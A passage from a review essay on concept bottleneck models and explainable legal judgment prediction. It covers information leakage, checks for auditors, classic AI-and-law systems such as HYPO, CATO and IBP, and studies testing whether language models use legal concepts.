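| Soft scores, joint training (λ = 0.01) | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Soft scores, independent training | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Hard scores | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard scores, concepts predicted in turn | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The last model nearly matches the leaky one on species and has far better concepts. The comparison favours the hard models somewhat, because they trained for longer and used a small neural network as the label predictor, while the soft models used a linear one. A legal tool that uses a linear predictor so that people can read its weights might gain less. Predicting the concepts one after another also takes more computing. On the hospital data, each pass through the training set took 173 seconds instead of 24.

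Hard scores cannot supply a missing concept, so Havasi and colleagues added a side channel, a set of unnamed yes-or-no values that the model learns from the data. Users can switch it off, in which case the model averages over its likely values and predicts from the named concepts alone. A completeness score shows how much the model needs it:

*C* = *I*(*y*; *c*) / *I*(*y*; *c*, *x*)

This score is the information the concepts carry about the label, divided by the information the concepts and the input carry about it together. A score of 1 means the list of concepts is complete. In the Article 6 example, the developers would know from a low score that something like duration was missing. The software could also show a lawyer two probabilities, with and without the side channel. A large gap between them would be a warning that the named concepts did not explain the prediction.

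A side channel works only if the label information goes into it. Mahinpei and colleagues added one spare value to a joint model with soft scores, hoping it would represent the missing third number. It did so inconsistently across runs, and the named scores still leaked.

A model can also decline to give concepts when it is unsure of them. Lockhart, Magazzeni and Veloso (2022), in *Learn to explain yourself, when you can*, describe an image model that does this. If no concept has a probability of at least 0.75, the model predicts the label by a second route from the input and gives no explanation. This protects accuracy, but a legal tool would then give no reasons in the most doubtful cases, where people need them most. It would be safer to withhold the label too and pass the case to a person. The rule also needs adapting, because each image in the study had exactly one true concept, so one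 confident score was enough. In the Article 6 example, the 0.9 for "delay by the applicant" would satisfy the rule even if the other three scores were guesses.

A related proposal, *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022), keeps soft scores but calculates them differently. It uses dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random, to estimate how uncertain each concept is.

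### The case for allowing leakage

Some researchers doubt that leakage needs a remedy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model that prevents all leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. The paper concludes that developers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it.

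On this view, leakage is benign if the model preserves the label information that the concepts lack (sufficiency) and keeps the information about each concept in the part of the model that an intervention changes (localisation). To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training loss term that measures how well the model predicts the label when every concept has its true value.

The supporting experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A model with 500 additional unnamed values identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without them. Its concept scores were almost as accurate as the independent model's, and interventions improved its predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in both models, about as many as in two training runs of the independent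 model. Without the extra training term, only 2.0 were the same.

This is a good argument for tasks in which people mainly want correct answers and find a partial explanation useful. But the two conditions do not guarantee that interventions are safe. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, proved that a model can satisfy localisation exactly and sufficiency almost exactly while interventions increase its error by any amount. The label predictor learns how the concept scores, including their errors, combine with the unnamed values. Correcting a score leaves the unnamed values unchanged, which can produce a combination that the label predictor handles badly.

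Verghese and colleagues also tested what happens when users correct only some of the concepts. They trained models on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the scores one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training term, the average error was lower after all 50 corrections than before any. But in 91.2% of the orders, it rose above its starting level at some point. A further training term that penalises harmful steps reduced this share to 51.4%, with almost no effect on accuracy. The increases were usually small, but a lawyer with little time will correct only one or two scores, so developers need to test partial corrections.

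Leakage is harder to defend when people must be able to contest the reasons for a decision. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions either if its concept list is incomplete. But explaining the outcome is different from explaining the model. An incomplete list cannot explain why the Court ruled as it did, but a strict bottleneck still shows everything the label predictor used. An applicant who gets an unfavourable prediction can therefore dispute the scores, the weights and the choice of concepts. If the model also used 500 unnamed values, the applicant could show that every named score was wrong and still get the same prediction, and nobody could say why.

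The largest weights are similar, but this problem remains because hundreds of small contributions can outweigh five large ones. The 26-point gain suggests that the unnamed values decided the answer for at least a quarter of the birds. Espinosa Zarlenga also sets aside the risk that leaked information includes unfair shortcuts, because all neural networks have this problem. That is true, but avoiding such shortcuts is a main reason to consider a concept model in law, where black-box models appear to have relied on place names.

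A strict model that is right less than half the time would not help the applicant either. In law, though, the better way to fix an incomplete list of concepts is to add the missing one. Duration can be listed as a named concept, and a program can calculate it from the dates in the file.

### Wrong labels and misleading names

Measures of leakage rely on correct concept labels. Labels may be wrong when they come from a foundation model (a large pretrained model that developers adapt to many tasks). *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) examined image classifiers whose concepts came from vision-language models, which relate pictures to text, and found that the concepts were often of poor quality. On computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, two methods using the same vision-language model both leaked. On photographs of celebrities, every model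 predicted the label better from its own scores for all the concepts than was possible from the true concept values.

Better labels helped keep concepts distinct. On the bird photographs, the method whose labels came from an object detector, which locates things in an image, did this better than the others. But human labels did not prevent leakage. In one comparison using smaller sets of concepts, the standard concept bottleneck model, which uses human labels, was the only one that leaked.

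These numbers come from images and do not measure how well language models label concepts in text. Language models are better suited to text than to images, but in Ludan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's agreement with people varied widely between tasks.

Correct labels do not ensure that a model uses the right evidence. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score, and found that the score for "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird and the score for "leg colour" did not depend on the leg, even with independent training. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) similarly found that models could score the length of a bird's bill without using the part of the image that showed the bill.

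How researchers labelled the birds probably contributed. All birds of a species share the same labels, so a photograph of a raven is labelled "black wings" even if the wings are hidden. A model can then do well by recognising the species and inferring its wing colour. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) cautions against concluding from such data that concept models can never use the right features, and recommends tests with labels for each image. Saliency maps are post-hoc explanations and may themselves be unfaithful.

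Annotators would label Article 6 cases one by one, which avoids the raven problem. But facts in case files also occur together. Complex cases tend to have long files, so a predictor could learn to score "complex case" by document length. The score would usually be right but would fail on a short file about a complex case, and the lawyer couldn't tell from the concept's name that the score was based on length.

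A language model that scores concepts directly has not been trained on the task's labels, so it cannot learn to pass extra information about the label to the label predictor through its concept scores. But if a judgment contains phrases that reveal who won, as the employment tribunal judgments did, the outcome can still affect the scores. For example, the model might rate the authorities as more inactive because the text implies that the applicant won. Developers can reduce this risk by removing the court's assessment before scoring, although the statement of facts may also contain hints.

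Names also affect how people understand a score. Bogani and colleagues renamed some of the concepts in their phishing data to make them less ambiguous to participants. Renaming a concept does not change what the model has learned to detect, so a clearer name helps only if it still describes what the annotators labelled.

### Checks for an auditor

An auditor can test for these problems with a sample of cases that people have labelled for both the concepts and the outcome. The people who label the concepts should not know the outcome, or it may influence their answers.

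1. Compare the scores with the human labels separately for each concept, since a good average can hide one unreliable concept.
2. Train a flexible predictor on the human labels and compare its accuracy with the model's. If the model does better, its scores probably leak. Repeat the test with one or two concepts at a time, as Margeloiu and colleagues did, because a long list can hide a leak.
3. Retrain the model with the same number of irrelevant concepts. If it still predicts much better than guessing, its original accuracy is weak evidence for the named concepts.
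4. Correct one or two scores at a time, in different orders, and count how often a right prediction becomes wrong.
5. Delete the passages that support a concept and check that its score falls. Then change names, places and the length of the file, and check that the score stays about the same. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, list sensitivity to small changes in the input among the main weaknesses of these models, so the auditor should also reword passages without changing their meaning.

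## How has law used its own concepts to predict decisions?

Researchers in AI and law were building two-step models more than thirty years before Koh and colleagues named the concept bottleneck. A person described a case as a list of legally relevant properties, and a program generated arguments about the outcome, or predicted it, from that list alone. The properties came from statutes and judgments, so lawyers already knew what they meant. The main difficulty was getting a program to find these properties in a text.

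### Factors in trade secret law

Much of this research concerns American trade secret law. In a typical case, a company sues a competitor for using its confidential product information. The company must show that the information was valuable, that it tried to keep the information secret, and that the competitor got hold of it by improper means or broke a confidence.

Researchers describe these cases with factors, which are typical patterns of facts that favour one side. For example, *Modeling Purposive Legal Argumentation and Case Outcome Prediction Using Argument Schemes* (Grabmair, 2016) lists five factors for *Dynamics Research v. Analytic Sciences*, a 1980 Massachusetts case that the defendant won.

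| Factor | Side it favours |
|---|---|
| The plaintiff was the only maker of the product | Plaintiff |
| The plaintiff took security measures | Plaintiff |
| The defendant agreed not to disclose the information | Plaintiff |
| The agreement did not specify what was confidential | Defendant |
| The plaintiff disclosed the information in a public forum | Defendant |

A factor is a concept with a hard score, since it is either present or absent. Brüninghaus and Ashley wrote in *Toward Adding Knowledge to Learning Algorithms for Indexing Legal Cases* that each factor can be seen as a concept. Unlike most concepts, a factor also has a direction that lawyers fix in advance.

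### Arguing from past cases

The first influential program of this kind was HYPO, which Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley presented in 1987. According to Bench-Capon's *HYPO'S Legacy*, it held 33 cases described on 13 dimensions. Three of these are scales, such as the number of outsiders to whom the plaintiff revealed the secret. The plaintiff's case is strongest at one end of each scale and the defendant's at the other. The other ten are yes-or-no facts, such as whether the defendant had made a non-disclosure agreement with the plaintiff.

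HYPO produces arguments for both sides in three steps. One side cites a similar case for the court to follow. The other side points out differences and cites cases that went the other way. The first side then replies. In a dispute over rivet manufacturing, HYPO cited *Space Aero v. Darling* for the plaintiff because it was the only one of the three closest precedents that a plaintiff had won. The defendant could answer that this plaintiff, unlike the one in *Space Aero*, had disclosed its secrets to outsiders, and could cite the other two precedents.

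Ashley and Vincent Aleven then built CATO to teach law students how to make such arguments. It replaced HYPO's dimensions with 26 factors and held 148 cases. Factors made cases easier to compare but hid a legal judgment. The parties could argue under HYPO about how many disclosures were too many, but in CATO the person coding the case decided that before the program started.

CATO also arranged the factors in a hierarchy under broader legal concerns, which helps show whether a difference between two cases matters. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2026) defines a distinction as a factor that makes the current case weaker than the precedent for the side that won the precedent. Under its definitions, that side can downplay the loss of a favourable factor if another factor supports the same concern. If no other factor does, the opponent can emphasise the distinction.

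Suppose a plaintiff won an earlier case in which the defendant had bribed an employee for information. In the new case, the defendant got the information by deception instead. The missing bribe distinguishes the two cases, but the plaintiff can downplay it because deception is also an improper way to get information. If there were no deception or other misconduct, the defendant could emphasise the missing bribe.

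Once someone has coded the factors, people can read every later step in CATO. The program never uses the text of the judgment, so its arguments cannot bypass the factors. However, its output does not show why the coder decided that a factor was present.

### How far precedents settle new cases

Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor showed in 1998 how to turn a coded precedent into rules. *Dynamics* gives three:

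1. If the product was unique, the plaintiff took security measures and the defendant agreed not to disclose, find for the plaintiff.
2. If the plaintiff disclosed the information publicly and the agreement was unspecific, find for the defendant.
3. Rule 2 takes priority over rule 1.

The third rule records who won and also settles some new cases, assuming that an extra factor never hurts the side it favours. If a later plaintiff has the same two weaknesses but took no security measures, the defendant has an even stronger case and should win. A plaintiff with an additional strength, such as proof of deception, could still argue for a different result.

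Precedents settle only a small share of possible cases in this way. CATO has 13 factors for each side, so each side has 2¹³, or 8,192, possible sets of factors, and there are about 67 million pairs of sets to compare. Bench-Capon notes that this is probably more than the number of cases courts have ever decided, although one decision can settle many comparisons. A program must therefore generalise beyond the precedents to predict most outcomes.

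### Predicting the outcome issue by issue

Issue-Based Prediction (IBP), which Stefanie Brüninghaus and Ashley developed in the early 2000s, generalises by dividing a case into legal issues. It assigns most of CATO's factors to five issues and combines the results with a fixed rule:

plaintiff wins = valuable ∧ kept secret ∧ (improper means ∨ (confidential relationship ∧ information used))

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". Brüninghaus and Ashley took this structure from the Restatement of Torts, a summary of American case law that many courts follow.

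For each issue, IBP checks which side the relevant factors favour. If they all favour one side, that side wins the issue. If they conflict, the program looks for past cases with the same combination of factors and adopts the majority result, provided it can explain away the exceptions. If it finds no such cases, it searches again with fewer factors. If that fails too, it makes no prediction on the issue.

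Grabmair reproduces the program's analysis of *Dynamics*:

| Issue | Relevant factors | Past cases with these factors | Side favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable | Unique product, public disclosure | One, for the defendant | Defendant |
| Kept secret | Security measures, agreement not to disclose, public disclosure | Four, for the defendant | Defendant |
| Confidential relationship | Agreement not to disclose | Not needed | Plaintiff |

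The plaintiff must win both of the first two issues, so IBP correctly predicted a win for the defendant. A lawyer can disagree with a specific step, for instance by arguing that the single precedent on value involved a different kind of disclosure. Anyone who reads the model can also see that IBP did not use the fact that the agreement was unspecific, because the model did not connect that factor to any issue.

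Brüninghaus and Ashley tested IBP on hand-coded cases, predicting each one from the others. Bench-Capon compiled the figures in the table. The test used a version of HYPO adapted to predict outcomes. Naive Bayes is a simple statistical method that estimates how strongly each factor is associated with a win for either side.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | No prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
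| IBP | 170 | 15 | 1 | 91.4% |
| Naive Bayes | 161 | 25 | 0 | 86.5% |
| HYPO | 127 | 9 | 50 | 68.3% |

HYPO was right in 93.4% of the cases for which it made a prediction, but it often made none.

IBP's accuracy may be somewhat lower than 91.4%. Grabmair rebuilt the program from its published description and reached 85.4% on 185 cases. He could not establish exactly which factors the original had assigned to which issues, so the difference may come from his version. On a smaller set of 121 cases, his version scored 81.0%, compared with 84.3% for naive Bayes and 61.2% for always predicting the more common outcome.

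IBP also relied on some expert help. Its developers had labelled four factors "knockout" factors, meaning that they favour the defendant so strongly that they can explain why an apparently similar plaintiff lost. Without these labels, Grabmair's version fell to 58.7%, partly because it declined to predict more often.

Naive Bayes used the same factors as IBP but no legal rules, and it did nearly as well in one comparison and better in the other. Most of the predictive information therefore seems to be in the factors. The issues mainly make the prediction easier for a lawyer to follow.

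Treating legal issues as separate can reduce a program's accuracy. Grabmair's program, VJAP, weighs factors by their effects on four values, such as fair competition and the protection of property. It predicted 79.3% of the 121 cases correctly when it could weigh factors across issues, and 69.4% when it could weigh them only within an issue. Grabmair concludes that courts do not decide the issues in isolation. A strong showing on secrecy, for example, might affect how a judge views a doubtful breach of confidence. The sample was too small for significance tests, but a difference of about ten points is a reason to test whether separating the issues lowers accuracy before building a legal tool that keeps them strictly separate.

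VJAP's best version, which cited only earlier cases, matched naive Bayes at 84.3% and could also write out its arguments, but some of its learned weights were unstable. Grabmair trained the program 121 times, leaving out a different case each time. Across those runs, the weight for how far a noncompetition agreement protects confidentiality was spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so it isn't a reliable finding about the law, even though people can read it.

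### Finding the factors in a text

All these results depend on people reading the cases and coding the factors. To automate this step, Brüninghaus and Ashley built SMILE, which learned from hand-coded examples to detect factors in short summaries of cases. It passed the factors to IBP, which predicted the outcome. In a concept bottleneck model, SMILE would be the concept predictor and IBP the label predictor.

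Bench-Capon puts the accuracy of the combined system close to 70%, so replacing hand-coded factors with machine-found ones lowered accuracy by about 20 points. IBP and naive Bayes differed by only five points in the same project, so the accuracy of the factors mattered much more than the method for combining them. If the more common outcome made up about 61% of cases here too, SMILE's errors removed around two-thirds of IBP's advantage over always predicting that outcome.

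*Dynamics* shows how one missed factor can reverse a prediction. If SMILE had missed the public disclosure, all the remaining factors that IBP uses would have favoured the plaintiff. IBP would then have resolved every issue those factors raised in the plaintiff's favour and predicted the wrong winner. Its explanation would have accurately reflected its computation, and it would have looked convincing because it omitted the disclosure. A lawyer could find the mistake only by going back to the case.

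The summaries used the language of the judgments but left out phrases about the outcome, so SMILE could not detect the winner directly from the text. It also detected factors better when the summaries used roles, such as "plaintiff", instead of people's names. IBP received only the factors, so it could not use other details in the summaries to predict the outcome. Readers could follow how IBP got from the factors to a prediction, but SMILE's text classifiers gave no comparable legal reasons for detecting a factor.

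The hand-coded figure probably overstates what a lawyer could achieve before a ruling. Analysts coded the factors from finished judgments, which, as Grabmair notes, tend to mention only the facts that mattered in the litigation. The researchers also chose cases to cover a wide range of factors and issues, so they are not a random sample of disputes. The 20-point gap is still informative because the same prediction method did much worse when a program supplied the factors.

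### A model of Article 6

*Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases* (Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023) applies the same approach to the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The researchers built their model from guides to the case law of the European Court of Human Rights instead of learning it from past outcomes. A lawyer who knows the case answers questions about the facts. The answers determine the basic factors, which determine broader factors and then issues, and the issues determine the verdict.

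The model is an abstract dialectical framework, a network of statements in which each statement has its own rule for when to accept it. The rule depends only on the statements directly below. For example, the model accepts that proceedings were fair and public if all six of these statements hold:

fair and public = reasonable time ∧ independent and impartial tribunal ∧ public hearing ∧ equality of arms ∧ access to a court ∧ legal certainty

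"Equality of arms" means that neither side had an unfair procedural advantage. Because the statements are joined by "and", a strong point cannot make up for a weak one. For example, an impartial judge does not make up for a case that took far too long. The weighted sum in the invented Article 6 example would allow one to offset the other, so rules fit this part of the law better.

This structure also makes the model easier to update. If the Court changes its approach to public hearings, developers can edit only the rule for that statement. A classifier trained on old judgments needs new examples before it can learn the change. Collenette and colleagues cite JURI Says, a machine-learning program that predicts new Strasbourg decisions. Its developers reported accuracy within the usual range of about 70% to 85%, but by July 2022 its overall accuracy on new cases was 59.1%. Changes in the law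 may explain part of that decline, though the program's monthly results also varied widely.

Collenette and colleagues tested their model on 40 cases and report 97% accuracy. They had already used ten of these to test an earlier version. The other 30 were new, and the Court had found a violation in half of them. The model got 29 of the new cases right. It got *Karanović v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* wrong because the researchers had mistakenly recorded one factor as present. With that factor corrected, it would have reached the Court's result. The model's printed reasoning helped the researchers trace the error.

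The Liverpool researchers compare their model's 97% with the 84% that Aletras and colleagues' text classifier achieved on 80 Article 6 cases. But the two systems performed different tasks. The classifier had to work from text, while the Liverpool model received factors that researchers had picked out by hand from published judgments. Some of those factors come close to legal conclusions. Someone who has decided that a defendant could not get access to a lawyer when the law required it has already done most of the difficult work. The 97% therefore shows that the rules can reproduce the Court's conclusions from suitable factors, but not how accurately lawyers could predict a judgment that the Court has yet to write.

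The paper acknowledges that the model includes no guidance on how to answer its questions, and proposes breaking them down further. For example, the question of whether a trial took too long could be split into questions about dates, adjournments and periods without activity. The answers would be easier to check, but the developers would need more rules to combine them.

The program reaches its verdict only through the factors, and every rule is readable, but a full explanation can be too long to be useful. The input for one case, *Marguš v. Croatia*, lists 30 factors, and the program prints a line for each statement it evaluates. Collenette and colleagues judged this more than a lay user could easily absorb.

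### The admissibility tool and its users

The team built a second tool for a narrower question, whether the Court would accept an application for consideration. About 90% of applications fail at this stage. Many of the criteria are formal, such as whether the applicant first went through the national courts, so they are easier to turn into rules than whether a trial was fair. Some require judgment, including whether an application is "manifestly ill-founded".

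The tool presents one question at a time and stops once it can give a recommendation. If the applicant is not a person, a group of persons or a legal entity, they are not a valid petitioner, and the tool recommends against applying. The explanation covers only the answers that led to this recommendation, and it is faithful because the program takes it directly from the rules it applied.

Three lawyers who work with the Convention tried an early version. All found it easy to use and thought it would save time, and two found its justifications sensible. Fourteen lawyers then tested a web version. Most said the explanations justified the recommendations and the tool would save them time. One asked for references to the most important cases, and another wanted a one- or two-page checklist instead of separate questions.

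The lawyers' opinions of the tool's usability were encouraging, but the surveys did not test whether they made better decisions with it. The paper also gives no accuracy figure for the tool's recommendations. The lawyers did not evaluate the Article 6 model, so their approval cannot be combined with its 97% accuracy as evidence for a single system.

### A neural network for the factors, rules for the verdict

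Collenette and colleagues proposed using machine learning to find the factors, so that a person would not have to answer every question by hand. Mumford and colleagues have pursued this hybrid design for Article 6. A neural network assigns factors to a case from its text, and the rules of the domain model then derive the verdict.

This approach divides the task as SMILE and IBP do, but uses a neural network in place of the older text classifiers. How the network identifies factors is opaque, but people can read the rules that turn those factors into a verdict. If the network passes on only whether each factor is present or absent, the verdict can depend only on those factors. Developers can also write the rules without using past outcomes, so the rules cannot learn to exploit hints about the outcome in a judgment. Those hints could still affect which factors the network finds.

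Under strict rules, a single error in the first step can make the verdict wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a network judged each of the six conditions for a fair and public hearing correctly 95% of the time, and that its errors were independent. In a case that met all six, it would get every one right with a probability of 0.95⁶, or about 0.74. In the other 26% of such cases, it would wrongly find at least one condition unmet, and the model would conclude that the hearing was unfair. A weighted sum might still give the right verdict despite a single mistake, but it would also allow the trade-offs that the law rules out. Developers could instead send a case to a lawyer whenever the verdict depends on a factor the network is unsure about.

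### Charges in Chinese criminal cases

Researchers working on Chinese criminal law used concepts to help predict charges that courts rarely see, because a classifier has few examples of them to learn from. *Few-Shot Charge Prediction with Discriminative Legal Attributes* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2018) defines ten attributes that many charges share, such as whether the crime involved violence or a motive of profit. Violence, for example, helps to separate robbery from theft. A network can learn to recognise violence from common charges and then use it to identify rare ones.

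The researchers labelled the attributes once for each charge instead of once for each case. This saved a great deal of work, but the labels describe what is typical of a charge and may not match the facts of a given case. The model predicted the charge from both the attributes and a general representation of the text. Users could read the predicted attributes, but these were not a complete explanation of the decision because the model could reach it without relying on them.

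*Iteratively Questioning and Answering for Interpretable Legal Judgment Prediction* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes QAjudge, a system with three parts. The first selects yes-or-no questions from a fixed set, the second answers them from the description of the facts, and the third predicts the judgment from those answers alone. Training rewards the system for asking few questions, which keeps the explanation short.

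A defendant's lawyer could read the questions and answers and dispute a wrong answer, but the networks that choose and answer the questions remain opaque. A short list of questions can also leave out a legally important one. If the system makes its prediction before reaching a question about self-defence, the record will contain no wrong answer to correct, although the missing question might have changed the result. Developers could make certain questions compulsory, even if that made the explanations longer.

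### Comparing cases for sentencing

A more recent project also finds similar cases, as HYPO did, but uses language models to fill in the concepts. Since 2012, Israeli courts have had to justify the range of punishment for an offence partly by referring to sentences in similar cases. Attorneys usually search for these cases by hand. In 2025, Bragilovski, Erza and colleagues developed a system to help attorneys with this search for weapons offences (*The Role of Conceptual Modeling in Explainable AI*).

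Three district attorneys worked out which properties make two weapons cases similar. Their list includes the weapon's type, condition and purpose, and how the defendant obtained, carried and used it. They ranked the values of a property by severity where this made sense, so a pistol counts as less serious than a submachine gun. The attorneys had previously compared cases as a whole and found it hard to state their criteria, so they considered the list useful even without the software.

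The system first uses classifiers, trained on 3,200 hand-labelled sentences from 137 judgments, to find the relevant passages. A language model then extracts the details from those passages, and a final model compares the details of two cases. Bragilovski and colleagues measured the extraction with the Dice coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of values match exactly and 0 when they share none. The best language model, DictaLM 2.0, averaged 0.70. It scored 0.94 on how the defendant used the weapon but only 0.40 on the weapon's condition.

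Such details need checking, as one of the paper's examples shows. The system extracts "submachine gun" from a sentence about trafficking in M16 weapons. An M16 is an assault rifle, and "assault rifle" was one of the permitted answers, though the mismatch may come from translating the Hebrew terms.

To test the comparison, the researchers rated 156 pairs of cases for similarity and tried two methods on the extracted properties. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had a precision of 0.70 (the share of pairs it labelled similar that really were) and a recall of 0.57 (the share of similar pairs it found). Claude, given the two lists of properties and no training examples, scored 0.68 on both.

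The researchers also compared the full system with FastText, an older embedding model that uses no legal concepts. The concept-based system improved F1 by roughly 10% and accuracy by about 20%. FastText had labelled most pairs as similar, which gave it high recall but poor precision. This result supports using concepts rather than a simple measure of textual similarity. It is weaker evidence that concepts outperform current language models, because the researchers called their tests of a GPT model on the raw cases unsatisfactory but reported no scores.

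As with SMILE, errors in the early stages lowered the final results. Performance was best when people extracted the properties used in the comparison, worse when a language model extracted them from hand-picked sentences, and worst when classifiers picked the sentences instead.

The comparison uses only the properties, so a judge's writing style or a defendant's name cannot affect it directly. Attorneys can read and correct the properties, but how the final step weighs them is less clear. In one example, Claude judged two cases similar on the grounds that both involved a conflict, a shooting and a weapon carried on the body, although one weapon was a pistol and the other an improvised submachine gun. This written justification may not reflect how it reached that judgment. An attorney who considers the type of weapon decisive can reject the match but cannot look up how much weight the weapon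 type received.

The attorneys adapted the list to drug offences in a fraction of the time they had spent on the first version, but they would still have to revise it when legislation or judicial practice changes. The more immediate problem is that no extraction method scored above 0.43 on the condition of the weapon, which was among the three properties that most often marked two cases as different in the random forest. An attorney who relies on the system should therefore check the weapon's condition against the judgments before citing a case as similar.

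## Do language models find and use legal concepts in case texts?

SMILE and the Israeli sentencing system both lost accuracy at the step where software turns a text into concepts. Language models have improved much since SMILE, so they may do this step better. They may also learn legal concepts just from being trained to predict outcomes. Researchers need different tests for these possibilities because a model can contain information about a concept without using it in a prediction, and it can label a concept correctly when asked even if its predictions depend on something else.

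### What a classifier trained on outcomes relies on

Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024), in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, examined LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT trained on legal texts. They trained it further on the facts of Strasbourg cases to classify each article of the Convention as one the applicant did not rely on, one the Court found violated, or one the applicant relied on but the Court did not find violated.

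The model reached an F1 of 96.0 on articles that nobody had relied on and 78.4 on violations, but only 17.0 on rejected claims. It recognised 87 of the 842 rejected claims in the test set and labelled 580 as claims that nobody had made. The model was therefore poor at telling good claims from bad ones, which is mainly what a lawyer needs when they already know which articles the client wants to rely on.

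Staliūnaitė and colleagues then used two post-hoc methods to rank the paragraphs of each case by importance. Integrated gradients starts from a blank text, moves gradually towards the real one and adds up how much each token changes the output. Contrastive explanation masks one paragraph at a time and measures how far this moves the model along the direction that separates two outcomes, such as a violation and a rejected claim. If the model relied on the same facts as the Court, the top paragraphs should often be those the Court cited in its reasoning. But the correlations were all within 0.094 of zero, on a scale from −1 to 1. Longformer, a network that can read longer documents, gave similarly weak correlations.

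One case concerned a father who wanted access to his daughter. The model correctly predicted that the Court would reject his claim of an unfair trial. The paragraph that the contrastive method ranked first supports this outcome, because it describes a request that the national court dismissed when he had not submitted the required documents. The paragraph ranked second describes the mother's refusal to cooperate with supervised meetings, which Staliūnaitė and colleagues read as pointing towards a violation. Both facts matter to the case, but a lawyer could not tell from the ranking why the model predicted no violation.

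We would expect low correlations if the model relied on grounds other than the Court's. They do not prove that it does, because both rankings are post-hoc explanations and may misdescribe the model. The correlations could also be low because the Court may cite only one of several paragraphs that contain the same fact.

### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure tests more directly whether a model needs a concept. The analyst removes information about the concept from the model's internal values and checks whether its predictions get worse. In the simplest case, one direction **w**, a vector of length 1, separates texts that have the concept from texts that lack it. The program removes that direction from the internal values **h** of each text:

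**h**′ = **h** − (**w** · **h**) **w**

If **h** is (3, 4) and **w** is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The first number carried the concept, and it is now 0 for every text. The program finds the direction to remove by training two components against each other. One is a linear classifier that detects the concept, and the other removes the direction that helps the classifier most. Training continues until the classifier does no better than always giving the more common answer.

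Staliūnaitė and colleagues erased 20 concepts from Article 6 cases, including "public hearing" and "reasonable time", and seven types of legal argument from cases on other articles. No erasure changed the outcome predictions by a statistically significant amount. The largest loss they report is 0.26 F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for rejected claims. They conclude that such models do not have a reliable basis in legal reasoning.

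Even the 0.26 drop is probably an overstatement, because the score of 0.39 with nothing erased and the score of 0.13 after an erasure seem to come from different sets of cases. Among the Article 6 test cases, the largest drop was 0.16, when erasing "allowed to fairly examine witnesses" lowered the score for predicting violations. Erasing "allowed time and facilities for defence" raised the same score by 0.07. The accuracy figures imply there were only about 32 of these test cases, so a few predictions could account for either change.

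A null result like this is convincing only if the concept was present to begin with. For 11 of the 20 Article 6 concepts, the linear classifier had an F1 of 0 on the test cases even before the erasure, so there was little or nothing to remove. This may be partly because annotators took the labels from the Court's legal reasoning, whereas the model read only the facts.

Another problem is that the researchers simplified the labels by counting a concept as present whether the annotators had recorded it as satisfied or not satisfied. Erasing "reasonable time" therefore removed the information that the length of the proceedings was in dispute, but did not target whether they had taken too long, which the outcome depends on.

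Erasing a concept may also leave a model's predictions largely unchanged even if the model uses that concept. "No unreasonable delays" is a separate concept on the list and overlaps with "reasonable time", so erasing one may leave most of the information in the other. The erasure also took place in the last layer, by which point the network could already have used the concept to work out its prediction. The experiment shows that the final step did not noticeably depend on any one of these labels, but it doesn't rule out that the network used legal concepts earlier, or in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect. The model's failure on nine out of ten rejected claims is more direct evidence that it lacked something a lawyer would use.

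### Passages that a lawyer could not follow

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, asked a legal expert to judge the passages that two methods extracted as the grounds for a model's predictions. They first had to correct the data. Of the 5,263 cases labelled "no violation" in the 2019 collection by Chalkidis and colleagues, only 1,143 were real findings of no violation. Most of the others were inadmissible applications, which the Court had refused to consider. A classifier trained on that collection learned partly to separate inadmissible applications from violations, so its F1 of 82.0 is weaker evidence that it can predict judgments than it seems. The 2021 collection had only 40 such errors among 1,045 cases.

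LEGAL-BERT reached an F1 of 0.77 on a new, balanced collection of 3,146 cases. Namazov and colleagues extracted rationales from the model with two methods, MaRC and ISR. MaRC learns which words it can blank out without changing the prediction. ISR tries several scoring methods on each text and keeps the passages whose removal changes the prediction most.

One expert read the facts of ten cases, five on Article 6 and five on Article 8, knowing that the Court had found a violation in each, and marked the passages that supported this. A second expert saw only the extracted passages and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were enough to conclude there had been one. The second expert answered no to both questions for the passages from ISR in nine of the ten cases, and for those from MaRC in seven.

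Many of MaRC's 168 passages were fragments such as "stated that, based". The first expert chose 91 passages, which were whole paragraphs or long continuous parts of them. The expert's passages still came to fewer tokens in total, 3,959 compared with MaRC's 5,183.

MaRC did well on two common measures of faithfulness. On scales where 1 is best, it scored 0.61 for how well its passages alone preserved the model's confidence and 0.78 for how much confidence fell without them. Randomly chosen passages scored 0.25 and 0.45. But when the model classified cases from MaRC's passages alone, its F1 was 0.58, not far above the 0.51 for random passages. The measures therefore conflict on both how faithful the passages are and whether they make sense to a lawyer.

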